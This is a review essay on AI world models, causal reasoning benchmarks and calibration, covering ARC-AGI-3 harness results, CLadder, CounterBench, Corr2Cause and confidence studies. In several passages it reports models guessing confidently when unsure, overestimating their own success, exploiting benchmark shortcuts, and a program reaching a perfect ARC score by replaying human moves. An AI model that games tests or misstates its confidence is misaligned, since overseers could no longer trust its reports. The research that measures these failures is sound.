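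The stronger models wrote down what they had worked out. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and derived equations for reflections, and ARC Prize credited Opus 5's lead to better logical reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that Astra made up a compact shorthand for each game. One note listed which coordinates to click for each operation, and another recorded a sequence of parts to extend and retract. In a separate test where Astra could also run code, it wrote a route finder for a maze game, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It used another script to check its predictions against what it observed. A person could read and test a world model written this way much more easily than a board that a probe finds in a network's activations.

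This progress counts against the claim that language models cannot form a working model of an unfamiliar environment, but it is unclear how unfamiliar the games still were. Developers can generate many similar games and train on them, and the *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with ARC Prize's two older benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' number-to-color code in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned it. Keeping the test games private and unlike the public ones reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

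The low early scores may also have more than one explanation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. If so, the early models may have failed partly because they had to read a picture as thousands of numbers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper had rejected this explanation because a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%. But that harness let the model process its past observations with Python code, which may have helped it perceive the grid as well as plan. On another game, the same harness left the model at 0%.

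### What the second harness adds

A model can use what it has learned about a game only if that information is in its context, the material that the harness supplies with each request. OpenAI investigated this in July because GPT-5.6 Sol's low score puzzled its researchers. Reasoning models produce private reasoning before they reply, and ARC Prize's harness discarded it after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

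OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. The first, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning available from one action to the next. The second, compaction, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as many output tokens.

This casts some doubt on ARC Prize's earlier analysis of failures. A model that loses its reasoning after every action would be likely to win a level without learning the game, whatever its abilities.

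Chollet accepted general settings that are available to all of a provider's customers, The Decoder reported, but still ruled out harnesses that someone had built for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to keep, and is the same for every provider. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own features for managing context, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with both at six levels of reasoning effort:

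| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best Provider Adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems able to solve the games would still need more actions than people.

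With the Standard harness, Astra did better with no reasoning effort than with low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning works things out in its visible reply, which this harness keeps.

The technology news site TNW pointed out that Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on Standard. But its headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, understates the model's role. Sol had the same two settings in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. Better memory helps only if the model has worked out something useful to remember. On the Standard harness, the best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about six weeks as newer models replaced Sol.

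### Where the lasting memory is

On one view, the gap between the two harnesses shows that the language model is incomplete. Playing a game doesn't change the network, so nothing learned in one run carries over to the next unless someone saves the model's notes. The software vendor Agno gave a smaller model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the notes that GPT-5.6 had written about the games, and Flash's score rose from 37% to 96% with no change to its network. Agno was reporting on its own product, and following a manual is easier than discovering the rules. Still, the result shows that what one model learns about a game can be stored entirely as text and given to another. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

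The opposing view is that the model should be judged together with its memory. The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage that no tester had. OpenAI also offers retained reasoning and compaction to its customers and uses them in ChatGPT; neither was built for these games. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* nevertheless describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary scaffolding that rival developers can't use.

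For high-stakes decisions, it makes sense to test the whole system, because that is what someone would deploy, but the result then applies only to that combination of model and harness. Changing the harness moved the same model's best score by 37 points, so an organization that changes how its agent stores or summarizes information can't assume earlier test results still hold. A summary could also omit a fact that a later decision depends on.

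The more effective memory is also harder to inspect. ARC Prize can read the notes that Astra carries forward with the Standard harness, but part of what Astra carries forward with the Provider Adapter is reasoning that ARC Prize can't see. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to be able to check a system's model of the world, so for them this would be a step backwards despite the higher score.

Some developers store the world model as a program instead. *Schema* (2026) describes agents that write out a game's rules in code, and the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes Tycho, which can build an executable world model and test it before planning with it. Tycho's developers report 100% on the public games. ARC Prize doesn't verify such results by default, and it has shown that a program can get a perfect score on these games by replaying human moves. The approach still shows that a lasting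 world model can be stored outside the network in a form people can check. Others would rather have the network itself keep learning after deployment.

### Small games and cheap mistakes

ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI. It notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result and each level has a definite goal. An agent in a hospital or a company often faces people who react unpredictably and goals that conflict.

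Mistakes in the games also have minor consequences. Some games have an undo, and human testers could restart a level at any time. Like Richens and colleagues' theorem, the games therefore leave out permanent harm. The score counts all actions equally, so a ruinous move lowers it no more than a harmless one if the player finishes in the same number of actions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that fewer actions mean less exposure to hazards, but that holds only if the actions are about equally dangerous.

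The games don't require a model to report how sure it is. The software enforces their limits, such as a maximum number of actions or, in one game, three lives, so a model never has to choose between keeping to a limit and winning. The games also reward experimenting, because a player without instructions can find out what a key does only by pressing it. But a doctor choosing a drug or an officer deciding whether to fire needs a good idea of what the action will cause before taking it.

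## Causal reasoning: from correlation to intervention

A doctor who can't try out a treatment first has to predict its effect, often from records of earlier patients. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three levels, and such records directly answer only the lowest. That level, association, covers what occurs together, such as how often patients who had the treatment recovered. The second, intervention, covers the results of acting, such as how often patients would recover if doctors gave them the treatment. The third, counterfactuals, covers how a different past would have turned out, such as whether a patient who had the treatment and died would have lived without it.

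Pearl distinguishes P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y among cases where X happened to occur, from P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y if someone makes X happen. Whoever decides whether to do X needs the second probability, because doing X means making it happen.

### Two treatments for kidney stones

A standard example compares the success rates of two treatments for kidney stones:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
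|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

B has the better overall record, yet A did better on small stones and on large ones. The reason is that doctors gave A mostly to patients with large stones, which are harder to treat. To predict what each treatment would do if every patient received it, one has to weight the results by how common each stone size is among all patients:

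P(Y|do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y|X, z) P(z)

Here z is the stone size. Of the 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones, so A would succeed in 0.93 × 0.51 + 0.73 × 0.49, or about 83% of cases. The same sum for B gives about 78%, which reverses the order of the overall rates in the table. Those rates use P(z|X) in place of P(z), so they weight each treatment's results by the mix of stone sizes among the patients who got it.

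The arithmetic is easy, but knowing when to use it is harder. Suppose z were blood pressure after treatment, and the treatments worked partly by changing it. Adjusting for z would then remove part of the effect the doctor wants to measure. If doctors had assigned the treatments at random, the overall rates would be the right ones, and B would be the better choice. The numbers could be identical in both cases, so choosing between the two calculations requires knowing the causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects.

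Counterfactual questions require still more information. Even if A would cure 83% of patients and B 78%, A might cure anywhere from about 24% to 100% of those for whom B fails, depending on how much the groups they cure overlap. A doctor choosing a treatment for the next patient can usually do without this figure, but an inquiry into whether A would have saved a patient who died after receiving B needs it.

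### Why coping with change requires a causal model

A system that has learned only associations can predict well as long as nobody changes how things are done. If a hospital started giving treatment B to everyone, a system that expected an 83% success rate would be wrong. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent can adapt to a wide enough range of changes only if it has learned a causal model.

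In Richens and Everitt's setting, an agent observes part of its environment and makes one decision, whose value (utility) depends on the decision and the environment. The changes are interventions on the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting all its values. They prove that, for almost all such tasks, anyone who knows the optimal decisions under every such intervention, and every random mixture of them, can reconstruct the causal graph, along with the probabilities of all the variables that influence the utility. The agent's regret, δ, is the gap between the best achievable expected utility and its own. When δ is small but not zero, the reconstruction is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ, and it may miss weak causal links.

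The proof works by finding the points at which the agent's decision switches, as does the proof of the later theorem that general agents contain world models. A simple example shows why these decisions contain causal information. Suppose a system diagnoses flu partly from coughing, and everyone then starts taking a cough suppressant. Flu causes coughing, so the medicine leaves the number of flu cases unchanged, and the system should stop treating the absence of a cough as a sign of health. If coughing caused flu, the medicine would prevent flu, and the system should diagnose it less often. The original records could look the same in both cases, so a system that adapts correctly must have got the direction of causation from some other source.

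The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment. It therefore covers diagnosing a patient but not treating one, where intervention matters most. It also doesn't show whether any LLM adapts this well. Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many different domains gives a system an incentive to learn a causal model, which supports the case for scaling. But the theorem implies that a system without such a model will do badly under some change in its environment, however good its earlier results were.

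### What a model can learn about causes from text

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) use Pearl's notation to state the sceptics' case against learning from text. LLMs learn P(Y|X), the probability of Y when X is observed, but acting requires P(Y|do(X)), the probability of Y when X is brought about by intervention. They admit that a different architecture wouldn't be enough by itself, since a world model trained only on observations can also learn false causes.

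This argument rests on the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that observations alone, without causal assumptions, can't uniquely determine the answers to questions about interventions. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) points out that scaled language models can get around this limit because text often states the causal assumptions. For example, an encyclopedia article can state that altitude affects temperature, which a reader couldn't determine from a table of altitudes and temperatures alone. A model can therefore answer causal questions correctly by learning which causal statements people tend to make.

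Zečević and colleagues conjecture that this is the only way LLMs get causal questions right. On their view, a model recites causal facts from its training text, including false ones, as a parrot would. They acknowledge that proving this would require tracing the facts in the training data and showing that reciting them minimizes the training error, which they consider close to infeasible. Their experiments test only whether models answer correctly. In one, which asked 20 questions about chains of causes (such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?"), GPT-3 got 9 right and GPT-4 got all 20. They suspect that GPT-4 may have trained on the questions, since an early version of the paper was already public.

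The conjecture assumes that a system can learn facts from text but not methods. But textbooks also explain how to run an experiment and when to adjust for a third variable, and a system might learn to apply those methods to cases nobody has written about. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this is possible.

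In one study, researchers trained a small transformer-based agent to imitate an expert who worked with five linked variables. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what changed, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The links differed from one episode to the next, but in training, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the agent systems in which E depended mainly on D. The agent discovered this link through its own experiments and used it to earn close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value.

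The agent can't have recited this link, because its training data contained no such link. Lampinen and colleagues also report that the language model Chinchilla could apply experimental strategies to new cases after seeing a few worked examples with explanations in its prompt. Passive training can therefore teach a system how to find causes, but the system must be able to act when it meets a new case, and the method failed when the agent could only observe. The agent also faced no penalty for experimenting, and an expert had shown exactly how to run the experiments.

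"Causal reasoning" in this debate covers at least three abilities: recalling known causes, calculating an effect from a supplied causal graph, and inferring the graph from new data. Zečević and colleagues argue mainly about recall, while Lampinen and colleagues' reply concerns finding causes, so both could be largely right.

### Recalling causes and calculating effects

In tests of recall, a model is given two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and has to pick which causes the other. Kıcıman and colleagues did influential early work of this kind in 2023. According to Lampinen and colleagues, Kıcıman's group saw LLMs as a possible source of causal priors, meaning starting assumptions that other evidence can correct. Such priors would help in the kidney-stone problem, where someone needs to know that stone size affects the choice of treatment and not the reverse. But a correct answer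 on such a test doesn't show that a model could work out a cause that its training text never mentioned.

To test calculation, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released CLadder in 2023, a program that generates causal questions. Each question describes a causal graph and usually gives some probabilities, then asks something with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions and tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. They also trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as the length of the question, the presence of certain words and which of two probabilities was larger. The table gives the percentage of correct answers overall and for four of the ten question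 types:

| | All questions | Effect of an intervention | Whether to adjust for a third variable | Two causes of a common effect | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 87 | 97 | 62 | 100 | 49 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 99 | 38 | 63 | 67 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 81 | 96 | 82 | 57 | 70 |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 95 | 100 | 92 | 95 | 94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 94 | 99 | 92 | 70 | 93 |

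The questions about whether to adjust are the closest to the kidney-stone problem. GPT-4 did no better than guessing on them, while the two newer models with reasoning got 92% right, though there were only 74 such questions.

Clarke and colleagues don't think these scores show causal reasoning. Comparing the first two probabilities given is enough to answer nearly all the questions about interventions, even those that give as many as seven. On the kidney-stone data, the similar shortcut of comparing overall rates picks the wrong treatment. CLadder's questions have also been public since 2023, so models may have trained on them and learned their patterns. Four smaller models that first scored 52% to 64% all scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples.

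The researchers then removed information needed for a proper calculation. Without the causal graph and the background statement, the accuracy of five frontier models fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. Even after the researchers deleted the probabilities, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could affect accuracy far more. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but when the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", it almost always answered incorrectly.

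This is good evidence that the models use shortcuts, but shortcuts don't explain all of the results. When two variables merely share a common effect, neither affects the other, so the right answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". The random forest learned this perfectly. A model that had absorbed CLadder's patterns should do best on these questions, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got only 70% right. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than guessing, while both reasoning models scored above 90%. They may have found some other pattern, or they may have worked out the answers.

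GPT-5.5 is even less likely to have succeeded by reciting known facts, since it did equally well when nonsense words replaced the variables (94%) and when the stated causes contradicted common sense (95%).

A second test appears to show that an old failure persists. *CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) has 1,200 questions of the form "X causes V1, V1 causes V2, V2 causes Y. Would Y occur if not X?", but with nonsense names and longer chains. Half the answers are yes, so guessing would score about 50%. GPT-4o scored 53%, or 76% with a prompt that led it through the causal steps. A more elaborate procedure that checked and retraced each step brought several models close to 90%. Clarke and colleagues gave the questions to newer models with what they call a "one-word prompt", and scores were again around 50%, even for GPT-5.5 (50.3%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (52.1%) with reasoning.

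These models can probably follow a chain of causes, since GPT-4 could. The wording of the questions may partly explain their low scores. "X causes V1" doesn't say that nothing else can cause V1, so a careful reader might refuse to conclude that Y wouldn't happen without X. A model that handled this ambiguity the same way every time could give the same answer to every question and score 50%. Chen and colleagues found that some older models did give a single answer to every question in most categories. The random forest scored 79%, so CounterBench may contain patterns that give away the answers too. Even if ambiguity explains the low scores, it would still be a practical problem, because people who describe a situation to an agent rarely list everything that could cause each event.

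### Finding causes in new data

Researchers can sometimes infer the direction of cause and effect without an experiment. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If no other variables are involved, A and B must both be causes of C. But if A and B are correlated and become independent once C is known, three causal graphs fit the data equally well: A may cause B by way of C, B may cause A by way of C, or C may cause both.

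In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a test called Corr2Cause on this logic. Each question lists all the correlations among two to six variables and proposes a causal claim. The model must decide whether the claim holds in every causal graph that fits those correlations. GPT-4 got an F1 score of 29 out of 100, while random guessing earns about 20. F1 combines the share of accepted claims that are valid with the share of valid claims that the model accepts. Only 21% of the claims GPT-4 accepted were valid; the correlations did not establish the rest. In medicine, accepting an unproven cause can lead to treatments that don't work.

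Further training raised the best score to 95, but it fell to 55 when the researchers rephrased the claims and to 68 when they renamed the variables. The model had apparently learned the style of the questions more than the logic.

Later work suggests that this failure was partly due to the procedure the models followed. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, prompted five LLMs to follow the PC algorithm, a standard method for finding causal graphs, one step at a time. The algorithm links every pair of variables, deletes the links that independence rules out, then determines the direction of the remaining links where it can. All five models improved, and the gains held when the questions were rephrased and the variables renamed. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models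 such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 outperform conventional LLMs on the same test.

Corr2Cause is easier than real data in one important way, because it tells the model that there are no hidden variables. In the kidney-stone example, this would be like guaranteeing that someone had recorded the stone sizes. Without those sizes, no calculation on the table would show that treatment A is better, and the doctor would need an experiment.

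The evidence on experimenting is the most recent and the least encouraging. Recent models did learn the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games by acting, but those games are deterministic. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead tested agents on systems with randomly generated causal graphs and equations, so prior knowledge of facts didn't help. It scored both the agent's answer to each problem and the causal graph the agent inferred. When GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort could only observe systems with six variables, it solved 92% of the problems, but its graphs had an F1 score of 0.47 out of 1.

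Such an agent is like the hospital that expects B to cure 83% of all patients. Its predictions may be accurate now, but by Richens and Everitt's reasoning, an agent with the wrong causal graph can't be relied on once conditions change.

Agents produced better graphs when they could combine observations with interventions. Even strong agents still struggled when relying on interventions alone, which suggests that choosing informative experiments is a separate skill. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (2026) tests this skill by limiting how many interventions an agent may make. It compares GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the PC algorithm and with a program that draws arrows at random. Some of the random arrows are correct by luck, so a low score above zero is not evidence that an agent has discovered anything.

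Yang and colleagues identify a major weakness in agents, which settled on a causal explanation before they had gathered enough evidence for it. Making the agents check whether the explanation was consistent with their evidence reduced the problem. An agent in a hospital often couldn't run another experiment, so it would have to recognize when the existing records were not enough to establish the cause.

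## Calibration: whether a model knows when it is wrong

An agent that recognizes when its evidence is too weak can hold back or ask a person. Its supervisors can also use its confidence to decide which answers to check. Both uses require good discrimination (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones), which good calibration doesn't guarantee.

### Three ways to score confidence

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort a model's answers into groups, or bins, with similar confidence. They compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

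ECE = Σ_b (n_b/N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. The Brier score works on single answers. It is the average squared gap between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. A system that always states 50% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.25. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

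Suppose three systems each answer 100 questions and get 80 right:

| System | Stated confidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 answers (80 right) | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| B | 96% on 75 answers (72 right), 32% on 25 (8 right) | 0 | 0.083 | 0.88 |
| C | 100% on 80 answers (all right), 90% on 20 (all wrong) | 0.18 | 0.162 | 1.00 |

System A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help identify the 20 wrong answers. A hospital that wanted a doctor to review the doubtful cases would have to send the doctor every case or none. System C is badly overconfident, yet someone who knew how its confidence related to its errors could catch every error by rejecting answers with confidence below 95%. The Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, so A and C get nearly the same score.

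C's problem is also easier to fix. A developer with enough answers marked right or wrong could rescale C's confidence so that 90% becomes 0%. Rescaling can't help A, because its right and wrong answers all have the same confidence.

### How training affects calibration

Early results were encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested Anthropic models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, most of them without instruction tuning. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models assigned to each option were close to how often that option was correct. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples, but it was sensitive to format and got significantly worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above".

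Pre-training may explain this good calibration. Suppose a token comes next with probability p, and the model gives it probability q. The model's average loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which is smallest when q = p. Statisticians call a loss with this property proper, and the Brier score has it too. Training on a proper loss rewards a model for giving accurate probabilities, even when it can't predict the token well.

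Later training can make a model's calibration worse. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites the best-known evidence, OpenAI's report on GPT-4, for the finding that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback harm calibration even when accuracy improves. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version tuned on example responses were both trained with proper losses and were better calibrated. The third version had also learned from preferences between responses, through a method without a proper loss, and was significantly miscalibrated.

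Later training doesn't always do this damage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than the base models at every size. Developers can also repair much of the damage afterwards. Kadavath and colleagues made models trained on human feedback fairly well calibrated by adjusting their temperature, a single number that makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used small pre-trained models to correct the confidence of post-trained ones. This cut ECE, which doesn't measure discrimination, from 21.2% to 7.0% for GPT-4o and, on medical exam questions, from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama-3.1-8B.

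The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so they couldn't separate its effect from that of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that such models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. If so, asking an agent to review its own work is a weaker check than presenting that work to it as someone else's.

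### Why language models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. The researchers explain how each stage of training contributes to such errors.

For pre-training, they compare writing true statements with recognizing them. Imagine a list in which half the statements are true and half are plausible errors chosen at random. Any language model can sort this list if one accepts every statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

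err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_sort is the share of the list that it sorts wrongly, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. They argue that δ is small after pre-training. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is about 1/364, because each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones. If a well-calibrated model sorts 10% of birthday statements wrongly, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will therefore be false.

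A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because nothing else about a person reveals it. For facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues rederive an earlier result that the error rate after pre-training should be at least the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if everything in its training text is true.

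The proof doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time. A different architecture trained to match the same text would make these errors too, although a poor architecture could add others. A model can avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but its output then no longer resembles the training text, so δ is large.

Later training could teach a model to write "I don't know" only when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none. If two models have the same knowledge, the one that always guesses will score higher, so developers who train for high scores will end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would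 help much while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

They propose changing how those benchmarks score answers. The instructions would state a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect a score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. If a model is 80% confident, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so it should output "I don't know" and score 0. At 95%, the expected score is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

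Under the rule, a model scores better by not answering when p is too low, but it can identify those cases only if its estimate of p is accurate. A model that is right 80% of the time but estimates 95% will answer because its estimate implies an average gain of half a point, when it will actually lose one point on average.

### Predicting success before and during a task

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested whether Llama, GPT and Claude models could predict their own success on 1,140 Python programming tasks. Each model estimated how likely it was to solve each task in a single attempt. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be very costly. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident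 and better at telling which tasks they would solve, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In a second experiment, models received nine contracts in a row. They could decline a contract, or accept it and earn $1 for a correct program and lose $1 for a faulty one. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5. Half the contracts were solvable, so a model would earn nothing on average by accepting them all, and 50 cents per contract by accepting only the solvable ones. The models could see all their earlier results and were told in the prompt that failing at a contract they had accepted was a sign of overconfidence.

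All the models still predicted success more than half the time. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned about nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more cautious and by the fifth contract was accepting only about half the time, which raised its profits, but it got no better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from the ones it couldn't. The models' decisions to accept or decline were roughly rational given the chances of success they stated, so the problem was their estimates.

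The researchers had to turn off private reasoning in these experiments, because a reasoning model could have solved the whole task before stating its confidence. They allowed it in the third experiment, where ten models worked on 499 software repairs with up to 70 tool calls each and were asked for their chance of success after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about the task. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs they would complete, but it also rose slowly on those they would fail, so by the later steps it separated the two less well than at the start. Several of these models separated them much better again when asked to reflect on the repair they had submitted.

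As they worked, most of the OpenAI models got better at distinguishing cases where they would succeed from cases where they would fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which developers have since replaced. The study also did not compare the models with people. Barkan and colleagues cite work on trivia and hand-drawn pictures in which LLMs told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better, so an overconfident agent might still be no worse at judging its own performance than the person it replaces.

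### Noticing an error while reasoning

A model that noticed its mistakes as it made them could go back before acting on them. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested this on four open models of 7 to 14.7 billion parameters. The models solved math problems in numbered steps, and after each step stated how confident they were in that step and in everything so far. Theron analyzed the problems that a model solved on some attempts but not others. Claude Opus 5.5 located the first error in each faulty solution without seeing the confidence figures. Theron checked a sample of 30 solutions by hand and agreed with Claude on 28.

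At the first error, the models' average confidence that everything was still correct ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%. Confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of Llama's errors and at no more than 1.6% of the other models' errors. Among steps at the same position in a solution, confidence predicted whether the solution had gone wrong little or no better than chance (AUROC 0.500 to 0.561, where 0.5 is chance). Step number alone was a much better predictor (0.69 to 0.74), since later steps are more likely to follow an error.

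Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the faulty step with either 95% or 10% and let the model continue. Phi-4 reached the right answer in 24.5% of continuations with the 10% figure, compared with 2.0% with the 95% figure. Llama did so in 20.8%, compared with 10.6%. The models could therefore sometimes repair an error after a sign of doubt, but they rarely expressed that doubt themselves.

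False alarms did harm as well. When the prompt told Llama to re-examine its work if confidence fell below 50%, the 10% figure at a correct step reduced its success rate from 76.2% to 53.4%. If an outside monitor flags steps, and a share π of its flags mark real errors, flagging helps only when

π > loss on correct steps / (gain on errors + loss on correct steps)

For Llama, the loss was 22.8 percentage points and the gain was 15.9, so at least 59% of the flags would have to be correct. The minimum was 28% for Qwen and 81% for Mistral.

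This is a small study by one author, and none of the four models was a reasoning model. Theron didn't ask the models to check their solutions in a separate pass, or test whether their token probabilities revealed errors that the stated percentages missed. The results are a good reason not to rely on the confidence a small model states as it works, but they don't show that language models generally can't detect their mistakes.

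### Turning uncertainty into a decision

Even accurate confidence is useful only if the model acts on it. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested this on six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. A model first estimates the chance that the student will drop out. It then sees the same facts with costs attached: unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000. Supporting the student is the better choice if the chance of dropping out is above

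p* = 100 / (100 + 1,000) ≈ 9%

When the models answered without writing out their reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just stated. That probability also changed when the prompt mentioned costs, even though the facts about the student were the same. The larger models in Barkan and colleagues' study acted much more consistently with their estimates, so this problem may mostly affect small models. Small models still matter, because an organization may choose one to keep its data on its own computers.

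Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on worked decisions. When the costs were presented in familiar ways and the models wrote out the calculation, three of the six made the wrong choice less than 2% of the time. The improvement carried over well to new subject areas but less well to new kinds of presentation, such as a bet instead of a protective measure. On completely new kinds of presentation, three of the models that wrote out the calculation did worse than before fine-tuning.

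Another version of the test left out one or both costs, so no decision could be justified. Before training, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in 11% to 43% of cases. After training, five of the six did so in at least 93%. Most of the models could therefore learn to recognize at least one kind of missing information and decline to decide.

But this training made models' decisions consistent with their own probability estimates without correcting those estimates. If a model puts the chance of dropping out at 5% when it is really 50%, withholding support still counts as a coherent decision.

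A model's confidence can be a good guide to which of its decisions need another look. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested models that choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, with no written reasoning. On one set of problems with explicit rules, a commercial model called JEV chose correctly 79.1% of the time, or 96.8% when it also received its own earlier answers to factual questions about the situation. Supplying those answers only when JEV's confidence was below 0.7, which happened in 38% of cases, still gave 93.2% accuracy.

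### A training incentive or a limit of the architecture

The evidence favors training, rather than a limit of the architecture, as the cause of overconfidence. Transformers can be well calibrated after pre-training, and later training made calibration worse in Mistral and better in Qwen3 without changing the architecture. Li, Krishnan and Padman found calibration errors from 2.6% to 26.6% among systems that mostly build on the same few open models, although these systems also differ in how they turn a model's output into a probability.

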